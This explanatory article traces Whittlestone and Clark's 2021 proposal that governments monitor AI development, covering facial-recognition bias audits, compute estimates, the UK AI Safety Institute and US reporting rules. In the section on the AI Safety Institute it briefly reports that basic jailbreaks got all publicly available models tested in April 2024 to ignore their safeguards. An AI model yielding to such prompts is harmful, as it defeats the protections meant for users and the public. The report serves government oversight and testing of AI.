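# Whittlestone and Clark's argument that governments should monitor AI development

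## What governments knew about AI before 2021, and why the authors thought it too little

*Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* is a working paper by Jess Whittlestone, then at the University of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), and Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic. They announced it on 31 August 2021. They argue that governments govern AI badly in large part because they lack detailed and timely information about it. They propose that governments build their own lasting capacity to measure AI systems and track the results over time.

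When the paper appeared, the release of ChatGPT was still fifteen months away, and no government ran an institute for testing general-purpose AI models.

### The authors

Whittlestone studied mathematics and philosophy as an undergraduate, then took a doctorate in behavioural science. During the doctorate she worked part-time for a year at the Behavioural Insights Team, a British organisation that applies behavioural research to public policy, where some of her projects advised government departments on data science and machine learning. In an April 2021 interview for CSER's *Meet the Researcher*, she recalled how keen policymakers were to use these tools "despite not really understanding what they could(n't) do". She also named the problem that the paper would take up four months later, an information asymmetry in which the developers of AI know more about it than the people trying to govern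 it.

Clark reported on technology for The Register and then Bloomberg before joining OpenAI, where he was strategy and communications director by April 2018 and policy director by June 2019. He then co-founded Anthropic, where he now leads an institute that studies AI's effects on society. Through most of this period he also worked on the AI Index, a Stanford-led project that compiles figures on AI research, performance and use. The paper's vocabulary is as much his as Whittlestone's. In describing his newsletter, *Import AI*, he writes of making a fast-moving technical world "legible" to many people and so solving "information asymmetries".

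Clark worked for one of the companies whose products governments would be measuring, but Whittlestone had no such tie. She moved in 2022 to the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, and a 2023 TIME profile presents her as wary of the conflicts of interest facing people who work on AI safety and governance within the industry.

### From a congressional hearing to GPT-2

Clark argued for government measurement of AI more than three years before the paper. On 18 April 2018 he testified to a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives, at the last of three hearings in the House Oversight Committee's *Game Changers* (2018) series on AI. In *Written Testimony of Jack Clark*, Clark (2018) said his work on the AI Index had shown him how many basic figures were missing. Nobody outside the self-driving car companies knew how fast those cars were improving, because the companies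 treated their performance data as proprietary. Robotics had no standard environments for testing. States and countries had little information on where businesses and public bodies were using AI, and hardly anyone was coordinating an assessment of whether the technology was ready for hospitals. Clark proposed that Congress make one agency the country's main measurer of AI, and suggested the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). He also raised the idea of reviving the Office of Technology Assessment, which had written more than 700 reports for the government between 1972 and 1995. According to FedScoop, the lawmakers and witnesses agreed that the government needed metrics for AI.

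OpenAI itself took up the idea ten months later, when it announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019. This language model, trained to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages, could continue a prompt with several coherent paragraphs. The company feared that people would use such a model for misleading news, impersonation and spam, so it published only a much smaller version. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), which Clark co-wrote, explains that decision and says governments should consider starting or enlarging programmes to track how AI spreads and affects society, and to measure "the progression in the capabilities of such systems".

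The request got little attention compared with the decision to hold the model back. That decision drew even more attention than the model's fluency, according to CSET's *GPT-2 Kickstarted the Conversation About Publication Norms in the AI Research Community*. Clark also forgot the request until 2024, when he reread the announcement for a five-year retrospective in *Import AI*. He quoted the request there in full and wrote that he was still confident in it, although he had come to doubt much else in AI policy. He counted the work on how governments could monitor AI among his later efforts to advance it.

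In 2019, companies also lacked evidence about AI. OpenAI said it wanted public measurement because it would give both companies and governments better evidence for decisions about what to publish. Four months after the announcement, Clark (2019), in *Written Testimony of Jack Clark*, told the House Intelligence Committee that OpenAI had not known how to gather evidence about the threat from GPT-2 systematically, or how to weigh that threat against the model's usefulness to scientists. By 2021 the emphasis had moved to the gap between what companies knew and what governments knew, but developers still do not know some of what a government would want to know about their AI systems.

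### How governments learned about AI

Governments had some technical knowledge of AI before 2021. Clark's 2018 testimony lists the American sources. DARPA and IARPA, the research agencies of the US military and the intelligence services, assessed particular aspects of AI by funding research and holding competitions. NIST was developing standards and ways of assessing systems, and in 2019 it tested more than a hundred facial recognition products. The Congressional Research Service and the Government Accountability Office, which both work for Congress, were also studying AI. Each of these efforts covered its own topic, and none gave ministers or legislators a continuously updated picture of what AI systems in general could do, how fast they were improving, or where companies were using them.

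For anything outside these topics, governments convened experts. Whittlestone and Clark call that way of gathering information "too ad-hoc and slow", and the history of deepfakes, convincing fake videos made with AI, supports their criticism fairly well. Clark dates the research behind deepfakes to 2014. The videos appeared in 2017, when people began to put celebrities' faces onto the bodies of actors in pornographic films. Clark described them to the House subcommittee in April 2018 and warned that politicians could be next. The House Intelligence Committee held its own hearing on deepfakes in June 2019. PBS NewsHour's *‘Deepfakes,’ manipulated videos under scrutiny by House committee* (2019) notes that a fake video of Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, had spread on Instagram the day before. Clark complained to that committee that AI usually improves faster than policy can respond,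 and that "a prerequisite to rapid response is knowing about the thing you're responding to".

The same chronology can also count against the argument. Members of Congress had heard about deepfakes from the same witness fourteen months earlier, so ignorance alone cannot explain their slowness. In 2018, however, Clark gave them a warning with examples but no figures on how convincing the fakes were, how many there were or how quickly either was changing, which made the warning easy to put off.

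Whittlestone and Clark accept that an ad hoc expert meeting can be the best instrument where people know very little, or where a field has just been through a series of rapid changes. But somebody first has to notice that a subject deserves a meeting. In AI, they argue, officials will often notice only if they already have continuous measurements that reveal a development, or a gap in what anyone can measure.

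### The diagnosis

Whittlestone and Clark begin by arguing that companies develop and release AI systems faster than legislatures and regulators can act. Markets for these systems were mostly unregulated in 2021, so a product that could do considerable harm could reach the public without any official having examined it. Governments then learned about the product and its effects at roughly the same time as everyone else. They were poorly placed to respond, because scrutinising a system takes tests, data and people who can interpret them, and governments had few of these in place.

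To explain the general problem, Whittlestone and Clark cite *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), in which David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described a dilemma. While a technology is young, a society could easily change its course, but nobody can yet foresee the harm it will do. By the time the harm is plain, industries and habits have grown up around the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. Monitoring is meant to ease the dilemma by helping governments see what is coming sooner. Collingridge himself put little trust in better foresight and advised societies to prefer technologies and decisions that they could correct later. Whittlestone and Clark are more hopeful because the AI products troubling governments in 2021 had spent well over a decade in research and development, where anyone who looked could have seen them. They also expect early information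 to permit lighter interventions than regulation, the kind of easy correction that Collingridge thought societies usually miss.

They name four cases in which governments had recently run into trouble:

- the rapid spread of facial recognition, chiefly through private companies such as Clearview AI, an American firm that sells police forces a tool for searching faces in photographs it has copied from the web;
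- deepfakes and related techniques for manipulating video;
- harmful biases in image-recognition and language systems already on the market;
- the radicalisation of parts of the population by the recommendation algorithms of platforms such as YouTube and Facebook.

The list illustrates the diagnosis more than it proves it. Whittlestone and Clark do not compare a government that had good measurements with one that lacked them, and they treat the effect of recommendation algorithms on radicalisation as settled, although researchers dispute its size. Accordingly, they claim only that a lack of information caused or worsened many of these difficulties, and that more information would make them easier to work on.

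Whittlestone and Clark use three comparisons to support their claim that governments can manage a field by numbers. Economic policy depends on the inflation rate, road planning depends on traffic counts, and the response to COVID-19 depended on basic data about who was ill. In each field, officials already had regular figures that they could compare with earlier ones to spot changes, and someone in government had the job of acting on those changes. Governments had nothing similar for AI. The three fields also differ in how easily governments can get the data, which matters for the rest of the argument. Statisticians can gather shop prices and count cars without special permission, but governments have to obtain medical data from hospitals and laboratories.

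### What was already public

Whittlestone and Clark modelled their proposal on how governments monitor prices and traffic. They argued that much of the information governments needed was already public, but that governments lacked a body to collect it and put it together. AI researchers published most of their work as free preprints, which made it easy to count papers and see which topics, institutions and countries were active. Researchers also compared their systems on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks. Clark told Congress in 2018 that the best systems on one widely used image-recognition test had improved from naming about 85 per cent of objects correctly in 2012 to around 98 per cent in 2017. A government tracking those results would have had good reason to expect commercial facial recognition before it arrived. Similar measures existed for the quality of synthetic images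 and for some forms of bias.

Public research even gave some indication of systems that nobody had built yet, through what researchers call scaling laws. A scaling law is a regular relationship between the resources that go into training an AI model and how well the model performs. For language models the usual yardstick is the "loss", a number for how badly the model predicts the next word, so that lower is better. In January 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, reported that the loss falls along a smooth curve as developers add compute, the amount of computation used in training. Where the size of the model and the amount of data grow in step, the relationship is roughly

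loss ∝ compute^(−0.05)

so that ten times the compute lowers the loss by about 11 per cent, and a further tenfold increase lowers it by about 11 per cent again. Researchers can fit such a curve to small, cheap models and extend it to a large one before anyone pays to train it. Whittlestone and Clark liken scaling laws to Moore's Law, the long-standing trend in computer chips that let planners estimate how much computing power a given sum would buy in a given year.

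The curve predicts a model's average error but not when a model will be able to write working software or a persuasive lie, a limit that matters to a government. Whittlestone and Clark claim only that it gives "a high-level indication" of what future systems will be able to do. An attentive official could still have learned a good deal from it. Clark recalls that people at OpenAI looked at GPT-2 and foresaw the larger models that would follow. In its public announcement, OpenAI described GPT-2 as a direct enlargement of an earlier model and said it expected more compute and data to improve performance further.

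Whittlestone and Clark attributed the "information asymmetry" mostly to the fact that companies worked with AI every day while governments had hardly anyone assigned to look at it. They did not accuse companies of hiding what their systems could do. VentureBeat interpreted the argument the same way in *An outline for government regulation of AI*, written the week the paper came out, and stressed the data that the industry already produces. To remedy governments' inattention, Whittlestone and Clark asked for staff, software and a budget. In a footnote, they ruled out the legal powers to demand documents or inspect systems that a government would need to counter concealment. Governments would examine commercially available systems and would not seek information "beyond the information a standard customer could expect to get". They allowed an exception for national security, where monitoring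 might draw on classified data or on confidential exchanges with companies about emerging threats.

This made the proposal modest and cheap to start, and easy for a company like Clark's to support, since it required almost nothing of companies. It also suited some of the authors' examples better than others. An official could use published test sets and a customer's account to check a facial recognition product for bias, but could not have found out which police forces were running searches on Clearview, or what YouTube's algorithm was recommending to millions of individual viewers, because only the companies held those records. Clark had met the same obstacle in 2018 with the makers of self-driving cars.

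The premise also depended on AI companies continuing to publish. In the GPT-2 announcement, a few lines before asking governments to start measuring, OpenAI quoted its charter, which said it expected safety and security concerns to "reduce our traditional publishing in the future".

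## The 2021 proposal: what to measure, who should do it and what it was for

Whittlestone and Clark distinguish measurement from monitoring. Measurement means gathering information that reduces uncertainty about something. It starts with deciding what the government needs to know, and then finding a test or dataset that can provide that information. Monitoring means repeating a measurement over time so that officials can see changes and act on them. For example, officials could measure how well speech recognition software handles regional accents by testing it once, and monitor it by repeating the test after every update.

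A government that keeps several such series can also compare them. For example, if AI tools for attacking computer systems were improving faster than tools for defending them, the government could put more money into defence.

### What governments would measure

The proposal covers AI systems already in use and capabilities still emerging from research. Officials would test systems in use for bias, robustness (whether a system keeps working when conditions change) and abilities that could be used for harmful as well as legitimate purposes. Where no good test existed, the government would pay someone to develop one. Testing systems in use is still comparatively neglected. Gasser et al. (2026) write in *AI's Measurement Trap* that far more money and attention go to assessing AI before release than to assessing how it performs afterwards.

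For new capabilities, the authors suggest four kinds of evidence:

- Research activity, which officials can follow through bibliometric analysis, the counting and mapping of papers. Computer vision accounted for 31.7 per cent of AI preprints in 2020, for instance.
- Progress on benchmarks. Officials could follow scores on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test, alongside scores on harder versions that use confusing photographs, cartoons or sculptures. If only the ordinary score rose, systems would be getting more capable without getting much more robust.
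- The inputs to AI, chiefly compute and data. Companies had gone from training image-recognition systems on millions of pictures to training them on billions.
- Technical maturity in fields that matter to a particular government. Britain might follow medical diagnosis, because the National Health Service holds data that could improve it. A security ministry might follow software that recognises the same pedestrian on different cameras.

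### Facial recognition as a worked example

The authors' fullest example is bias in software that analyses faces, which researchers had already measured in two quite different ways.

In April and May 2017, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018, *Gender Shades*) tested three commercial products that label a face as male or female, made by Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii (sold as Face++). Lighter-skinned people made up about 80 and 86 per cent of two existing test sets, so the researchers assembled a new one from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist settled each person's skin type on a six-point scale, which the researchers divided into a lighter and a darker half. The table gives the percentage of faces each product labelled wrongly.

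| Product | All faces | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3 | 20.8 | 6.0 | 1.7 | 0.0 |
| Face++ | 10.0 | 34.5 | 0.7 | 6.0 | 0.8 |
| IBM | 12.1 | 34.7 | 12.0 | 7.1 | 0.3 |

A buyer who saw only the first column would not have known about the problem. Differences in photograph quality could have explained some of the gap, so Buolamwini and Gebru looked separately at the South African portraits, which had consistent lighting and poses and included many people of both skin types. They found the same pattern there, and every South African face that Microsoft's product got wrong belonged to a darker-skinned woman.

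When researchers repeated the test in August 2018, all three companies had released new versions. IBM's error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen to about 17 per cent, and Microsoft's product now performed almost equally well on all four groups. The researchers also tested Amazon and Kairos for the first time, and Amazon's product mislabelled 31 per cent of darker-skinned women. (Whittlestone and Clark attribute the results for all five companies to the original study.) The three companies that researchers had already tested and named in public did much better than the two newly tested ones, but five companies are too few to prove much, and the new versions may have improved mainly on this kind of portrait.

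NIST studied a different task, face recognition, in which software decides whether two photographs show the same person. The software turns each face into a list of numbers, calculates how similar the two lists are, and reports a match if the similarity reaches a set threshold. A false negative, where the software fails to match two pictures of one person, might lock someone out of a phone, while a false positive, where it matches two different people, can put an innocent person on a list of suspects.

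Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019), in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*, ran 189 algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people. The photographs came from US government files of mugshots, visa and immigration applications, and border crossings. In one experiment, the team set each algorithm's threshold so that it wrongly matched two different white men once in 10,000 comparisons. They then kept that threshold and made three million comparisons within each of the other groups. One of the algorithms wrongly matched American Indian women at a rate of 0.0068, so relative to white men the error was

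0.0068 / 0.0001 = 68 times as common.

Across the study, false positive rates often differed between groups by a factor of ten to more than a hundred, while false negative rates usually differed by a factor of less than three. These gaps are avoidable. Several algorithms developed in China did not have higher error rates for East Asian faces, and a few highly accurate search algorithms showed no detectable difference in false positives between groups.

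### From audits to a continuous stream

Whittlestone and Clark treat both studies as occasional audits and want governments to produce such figures continuously. An agency would keep a fixed set of test photographs, buy access to each product as any customer does, and run the test at regular intervals and after each update. Whittlestone and Clark specify existing datasets so that the government does not collect photographs of more people's faces. A regulator could use the results to find products that fall short of a standard and to check that products that passed still pass after being retrained. Publishing the results would give companies another reason to close the gaps.

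A regulator can only fail a product if someone has set a limit. In 2019, Grother and colleagues pointed out that nobody had ever formally specified how large a difference between groups was tolerable for any biometric application.

NIST was also closer to continuous monitoring than the 2021 paper suggests. Since 2017, it had reported roughly every month on demographic differences in algorithms that compare one photograph with another. NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, a public table last updated in March 2025, gives each algorithm's lowest and highest false positive rates across groups defined by region, age and sex, and the ratio between them. But the differences remained in 2019, after two years of regular reporting. Grother and colleagues thought some developers might have responded, but noted that developers entered the tests mainly to reduce their overall false negative rates. They planned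 to change the reporting to encourage developers to equalise false positive rates across groups.

The two studies also had different kinds of access. Buolamwini and Gebru could test products on sale without their makers' help, but they had only 1,270 faces. NIST had millions of faces but tested only the algorithms that developers chose to submit, often prototypes, and not the finished commercial products that contain them. The Next Web (2019) reported that Amazon, which sold its Rekognition software to American police forces, had not taken part; Amazon has said that NIST's test cannot easily handle a cloud service. NIST later renamed and divided the programme but did not change the submission procedures, according to its *Face Technology Evaluations*. Whittlestone and Clark's version would have combined a government's test data with a customer's access to products, so that no company could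 avoid testing by declining to submit.

### Research attention and compute

Whittlestone and Clark would guide research funding by comparing the number of papers published in a field with how fast its benchmark scores rise. A field with few papers and quickly rising scores may be a good place for extra money. Many papers and flat scores suggest that researchers have met an obstacle that funding should target. Scores also flatten when systems have nearly reached the top of a test, so someone who knows the field has to interpret the comparison.

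Progress in robotics was harder to measure because researchers had no easy way to compare one laboratory's robots with another's, even though the field was among the fastest-growing areas of AI by number of preprints between 2015 and 2020. Amazon held a yearly contest for robots that picked items off shelves from 2015 to 2017. It then stopped, and the authors understood that this was because progress had disappointed the company. A government could have counted the papers but would have had few test results to compare them with, so the authors suggest that governments help create better tests.

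Compute could serve as an early warning. Given the scaling laws, a government that knows who is using unusually large amounts can guess who will soon have the most powerful language models. In 2021, officials could often work out the amount from published papers. For a language model, the usual estimate is

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

where parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model and tokens are the words and word fragments it reads in training. OpenAI published both figures for GPT-3, the much larger successor to GPT-2, in 2020. With 175 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, the formula gives about 3 × 10²³ calculations. Officials cannot do this sum if a company withholds either figure, and a paper normally appears after training has finished, which is late for an early warning. The estimates have a second use, in science funding. If the compute for important experiments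 becomes ten or a hundred times more expensive, the authors want governments to make sure that some publicly funded researchers can still run them.

### Information and influence

Altogether the authors describe six uses for the measurements. Some mainly inform the government's own decisions, and others give it influence over what companies build:

- For information, a government could compare its research and industry with other countries', decide which research to fund, and watch for early signs of risk or opportunity.
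- For influence, it could test products against regulation, such as the AI law that the European Union had proposed in April 2021. It could publish rankings of the fairest or most energy-efficient systems, along the lines of the American Energy Star label for appliances. It could also help set the standards for assessing a system's impact, because companies that controlled those standards would in effect "mark their own work".

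Measurements meant to influence companies need to be better than those for other uses. A rough count of papers can still help a research council, but once a ranking affects sales, companies will work to raise their scores, whether or not the scores measure what the government cares about. Gasser et al. start from this idea that measurement changes what it measures. Whittlestone and Clark welcome the effect, since a fairness ranking that left products unchanged would have failed. They worry less about companies improving only the score.

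### Who would do the work

The government would choose the questions and keep the core infrastructure, meaning the combined datasets, search tools and indexes. Universities, companies and other outside bodies could do some of the work under contracts or grants, especially where it needed deep technical expertise.

Whittlestone and Clark give three reasons for building much of this capacity inside government. Staff who work alongside policymakers are more likely to answer policymakers' questions. The work also trains public servants to understand advanced AI and advise other departments. A government that owns its tools can also apply them to new questions and depends less on outside suppliers. They add that think tanks and universities often lack a government's access to national data, and that their projects may not last. One of the projects they have in mind is Stanford's AI Index, which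 Clark worked on.

They leave the size of the organisation open. A government could fund existing teams that already do similar work, create a new team or department, or have a small central team coordinate a network of agencies and academics. They put no price on any of these and recommend starting with pilot projects. Their eight suggestions include:

- using counts of papers and technical results to find where a country's AI research is strong or weak;
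- holding competitions to find weaknesses in widely used image-recognition systems;
- keeping a national record of harm caused by AI, similar to the AI Incident Database that the Partnership on AI, a non-profit organisation, launched in 2020;
- counting the AI systems in use in each sector of the economy;
- tracking how much of the talent, compute and data each company or country controls.

A government could start on the first two using public information and products on sale, but the last two would soon require figures that companies do not publish.

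Whittlestone and Clark also warned that a government might set up a measurement body with poor links to the rest of government, which might then produce information that nobody could use in a decision. To prevent this, they proposed building each early project around a clear policy need and identifying the officials who want the results. Face recognition suggests that the danger was real. NIST measured demographic differences regularly and well, but officials had no rule for what to do about a given result.

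### What a customer cannot see

In a footnote, Whittlestone and Clark limit governments to a customer's view of AI products and reject "gaining privileged access to internal IP" (a company's intellectual property). They attach the footnote to a question about how people are using different AI capabilities across society, which is one of the hardest for a customer to answer.

The limit keeps the programme cheap and lets a country without large AI companies test products as well as the United States can. Outside researchers can buy the same product and check the result. Companies keep their secrets, so officials do not have to store and protect them.

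However, a customer cannot test a model that is not for sale. OpenAI did not publish the full GPT-2 until November 2019, nearly nine months after announcing it. A government that kept to the footnote could not have tested the model that worried its makers until then. Officials might have learned from an estimate of compute that a powerful model existed, but not what it could do. This is why the testing institutes that governments founded from 2023 onwards sought access to models before release.

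Customers also see very little of what other customers do. A 2025 position paper, *Position: Governments Need to Increase and Interconnect Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI*, calls for governments to combine information on how people use AI with records of incidents and wider effects on society. Companies hold some of this data, such as records of what models produce in use. Governments can at least list the AI systems they use themselves without asking a company for secrets. Amsterdam and Helsinki were already publishing such lists in 2021, as VentureBeat noted in its article on Whittlestone and Clark's proposal.

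The national security exception weakens the limit considerably. One of the authors' examples of a security-relevant capability is AI that can attack or defend software on its own. In 2021 it was fairly easy to think of this as a specialised field, separate from commercial chatbots or image recognition. But if a general-purpose model can both write business letters and break into computer networks, almost any request for inside information could fall under the exception. The authors do not say who would decide when the exception applies, or whether a company could refuse.

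### Three predictions

Whittlestone and Clark end with what they expect over "the coming years" if governments do not adopt the proposal. They give no dates or probabilities and promise only "some version" of each outcome. They also do not say how much monitoring would count as adoption, which makes the predictions harder to judge where governments have adopted the plan in part. Each one nevertheless makes claims that later events can support or contradict:

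1. Companies will take advantage of the lack of monitoring to deploy AI that harms people other than its buyers and sellers, and governments will lack the tools to deal with it. Harm alone would not confirm this. The missing measurements must also have helped the company to go ahead, and the government must have been unable to respond.
2. The gap between what companies and governments know will widen. As a result, some deployments will come as unpleasant surprises to policymakers, who will then make "hurried, imprecise, and uninformed" laws. A surprise followed by careful legislation, or by none, would bear out only part of this prediction.
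3. Others will fill the gap in information. Most likely, the private sector will pay for organisations whose ways of measuring and monitoring AI suit narrow commercial interests more than the public's. To check this, one has to ask both who pays for the measuring and whether the choice of what to measure favours the companies.

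## 2022 to 2024: safety institutes, reporting rules and how much they owe to the paper

Whittlestone and Clark had relied heavily on public benchmark scores and on the technical details that companies published about their models. By the spring of 2023 both had become less useful.

In *Information Markets and AI Development*, a chapter of *The Oxford Handbook of AI Governance*, Clark (2023) warned that benchmarks were "becoming irrelevant at an increasing rate". Each time the best systems near the top of a test, researchers move to a harder one, and officials who follow the scores must start a new series. Clark also thought that most governments were becoming less able to understand AI accurately, just as companies were starting to deploy it widely. He proposed much the same remedy as in 2021.

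Less than two months after the chapter came out in January 2023, OpenAI released GPT-4 with a technical report that left out most of what a government monitoring AI development would have looked for. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Keeping an eye on AI* (2023) lists the omissions as the model's size and architecture, the hardware, the compute used in training, the make-up of the dataset and the training method. OpenAI cited competition and the safety implications of large models. Anyone could estimate GPT-3's training compute by multiplying two published figures, but OpenAI published neither figure for GPT-4. The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023) records that in November 2023 Matt Clifford, the prime minister's representative for an international summit on AI safety, gave MPs only a rumour that training GPT-4 had cost about $60 million.

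### From public data to disclosure

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies the social effects of data and AI, published its report in July 2023 with support from a government department's research programme. The institute took its definitions of measurement and monitoring directly from Whittlestone and Clark, and like them it recommended starting with small pilot projects that met a specific policy need.

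The institute then went further than Whittlestone and Clark had. It reviewed seven existing efforts to track AI, including a database where the research group Epoch records the size, compute and cost of large models. Epoch depended on companies to publish these figures or enough information to estimate them, so its database would miss unreleased models and always be out of date. The institute argued that a government could do better because companies might trust it with commercial secrets, and it could pass a law requiring disclosure if they did not.

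The institute therefore suggested that government could require developers to report compute and training data in a standard form. Cloud companies could make customers document large training runs as a condition of renting computers. Developers could share more sensitive information in confidence, and if they refused, the law could require disclosure for systems above a certain level of risk. The institute argued that an elected government has the legitimacy to decide which information is too dangerous to spread and which it needs in order to regulate, and that OpenAI had made that decision alone.

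Its pilots were milder. One would create a national record of harm from AI, as in the 2021 paper, but would also include incidents that regulators knew about and had not made public. Another would combine companies' own figures on compute with import and export-control records. A third would have the government ask companies to notify it before they began large training runs, though they would not have to respond.

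A month earlier, in June 2023, Mulani and Whittlestone had made a similar argument in *Proposing a Foundation Model Information-Sharing Regime for the UK*. They observed that public information about leading models was becoming scarcer, and proposed that companies voluntarily send the government a "training run report" on each of their most powerful new models. Companies would update the report before and during training, and before and after release, with the first version ideally arriving at least a month before training began. The reports would cover the company's own test results, the amount of compute, the number and type of chips, and the location of the computers.

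Three companies had just promised the government early access to their models, but Mulani and Whittlestone did not think access could replace the reports, because officials lacked the expertise to repeat some of the companies' tests and could not try a model until it had been trained. Whittlestone was now asking for information that no customer could get, less than two years after the footnote in her paper with Clark that limited governments to what a customer could see.

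### The AI Safety Institute

On 24 April 2023 the British government announced £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce. A foundation model is a general-purpose model that companies can adapt to many tasks. The government modelled the taskforce on its COVID-19 Vaccines Taskforce, according to insideHPC's *UK Announces £100M for AI Foundation Model Taskforce* (2023). The law firm Akin Gump's summary, *The United Kingdom announces that it will devote £100 million* (2023), describes a plan to build "sovereign" British AI that could rival products like ChatGPT, and monitoring was not the main aim at first.

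The taskforce turned towards safety within months. In June 2023, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Clark's company, Anthropic, promised it early or priority access to their models. The taskforce's chair was Ian Hogarth, an investor who co-wrote the annual *State of AI Report*, one of the seven tracking efforts that the Ada Lovelace Institute reviewed. In November 2023 the government turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute (AISI), which it renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Hogarth recalls in the institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024) that the responsible department employed one AI researcher when he arrived in June 2023. By May 2024 AISI had more than 30 technical researchers, whereas Mulani and Whittlestone had asked for a policy manager and two experts.

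In *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the UK government said the institute's mission was to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. That mission would have fitted easily into the 2021 paper. The institute would test advanced systems, do research and pass information between companies, governments and the public. It was not a regulator, would not certify any system as safe, and took no responsibility for companies' decisions about release.

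The method was new, and Clifford explained the reasoning behind it to MPs in the week after the government's summit at Bletchley Park. OpenAI finished GPT-4 in the summer of 2022 and then tested it for six months, mostly with its own staff. Clifford thought this was responsible but saw two weaknesses in relying on it. Companies lack the secret knowledge of cyber and biological threats needed to test for the worst dangers. OpenAI also had serious competitors by late 2023, so each month of testing would put it at a greater disadvantage. At the summit, nine leading developers had agreed to work with governments on testing their next models before release.

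Clifford also said that a government should, at a minimum, be able to use a model in every way that the public will. If a company plans to offer only a chatbot, officials can test the chatbot. If customers will be able to retrain the model on their own data, officials must be able to try that too, and if the company will publish the whole model, they need the whole model. AISI had arranged that companies would not use its questions to train later models.

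This minimum is close to the customer's view described in 2021, except that the government gets it before the product goes on sale. The government needs the company's consent for this early access, and in 2023 companies gave it voluntarily. Whittlestone and Clark wrote about companies that knew more than governments, whereas Clifford's case for official testing rested partly on what governments knew and companies did not. Whittlestone and Clark had mentioned confidential exchanges about security threats as an exception to their rule, but AISI made such exchanges a central part of its work.

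By May 2024 AISI had tested at least one model before its release. But its first published technical results came from April 2024 tests of models already available to the public. The researchers found that even basic "jailbreaks", prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards, worked on all of them. A government that kept to the 2021 footnote could have learned this too. AISI also released its testing software, Inspect, for free, so outsiders could run similar tests on any model they could access.

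### Reporting to governments

In the United States, President Biden signed an executive order on 30 October 2023 that required developers of the most powerful models to tell the federal government about their training activities, who owned and held the finished models, and the results of red-team tests, in which people deliberately try to make a model do harm. At first the requirement applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, or more than 10²³ for models trained mainly on genetic sequences.

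The general threshold was more than 300 times the compute behind GPT-3. By the usual estimate, a company would reach it by training a model of one trillion parameters on about 17 trillion tokens:

6 × 10¹² × 1.7 × 10¹³ ≈ 10²⁶

Developers could keep both figures to themselves, so the system depended on them to recognise that the duty applied. In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) point out that the order also did not specify exactly what the reports had to contain or what form they should take. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, less than fifteen months after Biden signed it.

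Kolt and colleagues, some of whom worked at Google DeepMind, designed a fuller scheme. They cite Whittlestone and Clark and start from the same complaint, which they illustrate well by pointing out that early drafts of the European Union's AI Act did not address foundation models. Their scheme would have developers report three kinds of information to different audiences.

| Information | Examples | Recipients |
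|---|---|---|
| Development and deployment | Current and upcoming training runs, compute, training data, how people use the model | Government only |
| Risks and harms | Test results, accidents and near misses, signs of dangerous abilities | Government, other participating developers, independent experts |
| Mitigations | Safeguards, security standards, internal audits | Government, other participating developers, independent experts |

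In cybersecurity, for instance, only the government would learn which data centres a company had used for training. If the model had found an unknown flaw in someone's software, the government, rival developers and outside experts would all be told. A developer would receive other companies' reports only if it contributed its own, which gives it a reason to join. Some information fits more than one row. A new technique for making a model follow instructions is a safeguard, but it may also be a trade secret that improves the product, and Kolt and colleagues leave open who should see it.

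A duty to report can also discourage thorough testing, because a company must hand over bad results and might be sued over them. Mulani and Whittlestone had the same worry. Kolt and colleagues suggest protecting companies from liability that arises from taking part, while penalizing false or careless reports. They would let the scheme start as voluntary.

### How much came from the paper

The clearest evidence of the paper's influence is that others cite it. The Ada Lovelace Institute built its report on the paper's definitions, and Kolt and colleagues cite the paper twice. Both were advising governments, but neither citation shows that a government acted on the paper.

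In an essay looking back at GPT-2, Clark (2024, *Import AI 375*) lists the paper among several efforts to promote government monitoring of AI, along with arguing for more money for NIST, testifying to Congress and taking part in the summits at Bletchley and Seoul. He had proposed NIST as the country's main measurer of AI in 2018, and it later became the home of the American AI Safety Institute. This shows that Clark was persistent and had access to the right people, but not that officials chose NIST because of him, since it was already testing AI systems and was an obvious candidate.

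His list also includes "regulatory markets", a proposal he developed with the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield. Governments would set the results they want and license private regulators, and AI companies would have to hire one of them. Hadfield's *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (2026) still discusses such markets, along with official registers of frontier models.

In Britain, the paper's links to AISI are through people. Whittlestone and Clark thank Matt Clifford for comments on drafts, and he interviewed them both about the paper on his podcast. In the spring of 2023 he helped design the taskforce that became AISI, according to TIME's *Matt Clifford* (2024). Jade Leung, who joined that October and became chief technology officer, had written *Model evaluation for extreme risks* with Whittlestone, Clark and 18 others. That paper, from May 2023, is about testing models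 for dangerous abilities. It is closer to AISI's daily work than the 2021 proposal is, but with so many authors it is hard to tell who contributed which idea.

At least one of the people who designed the taskforce therefore knew the argument well, but it is harder to say whether he used it. The government did not mention the paper when it set out AISI's mission and functions, and Hogarth did not mention it in his 2024 report. In the foreword to the founding document, the minister gave a different cause, calling the release of ChatGPT "a Sputnik moment for humanity". The government also had advice from its AI Council, a group of outside experts. In a December 2022 memo, the council urged rapid action to build national capability, and it followed the memo with *The UK foundation models opportunity* (2023) in the month the taskforce was launched. The taskforce's first stated purpose is much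 closer to that advice than to the 2021 paper.

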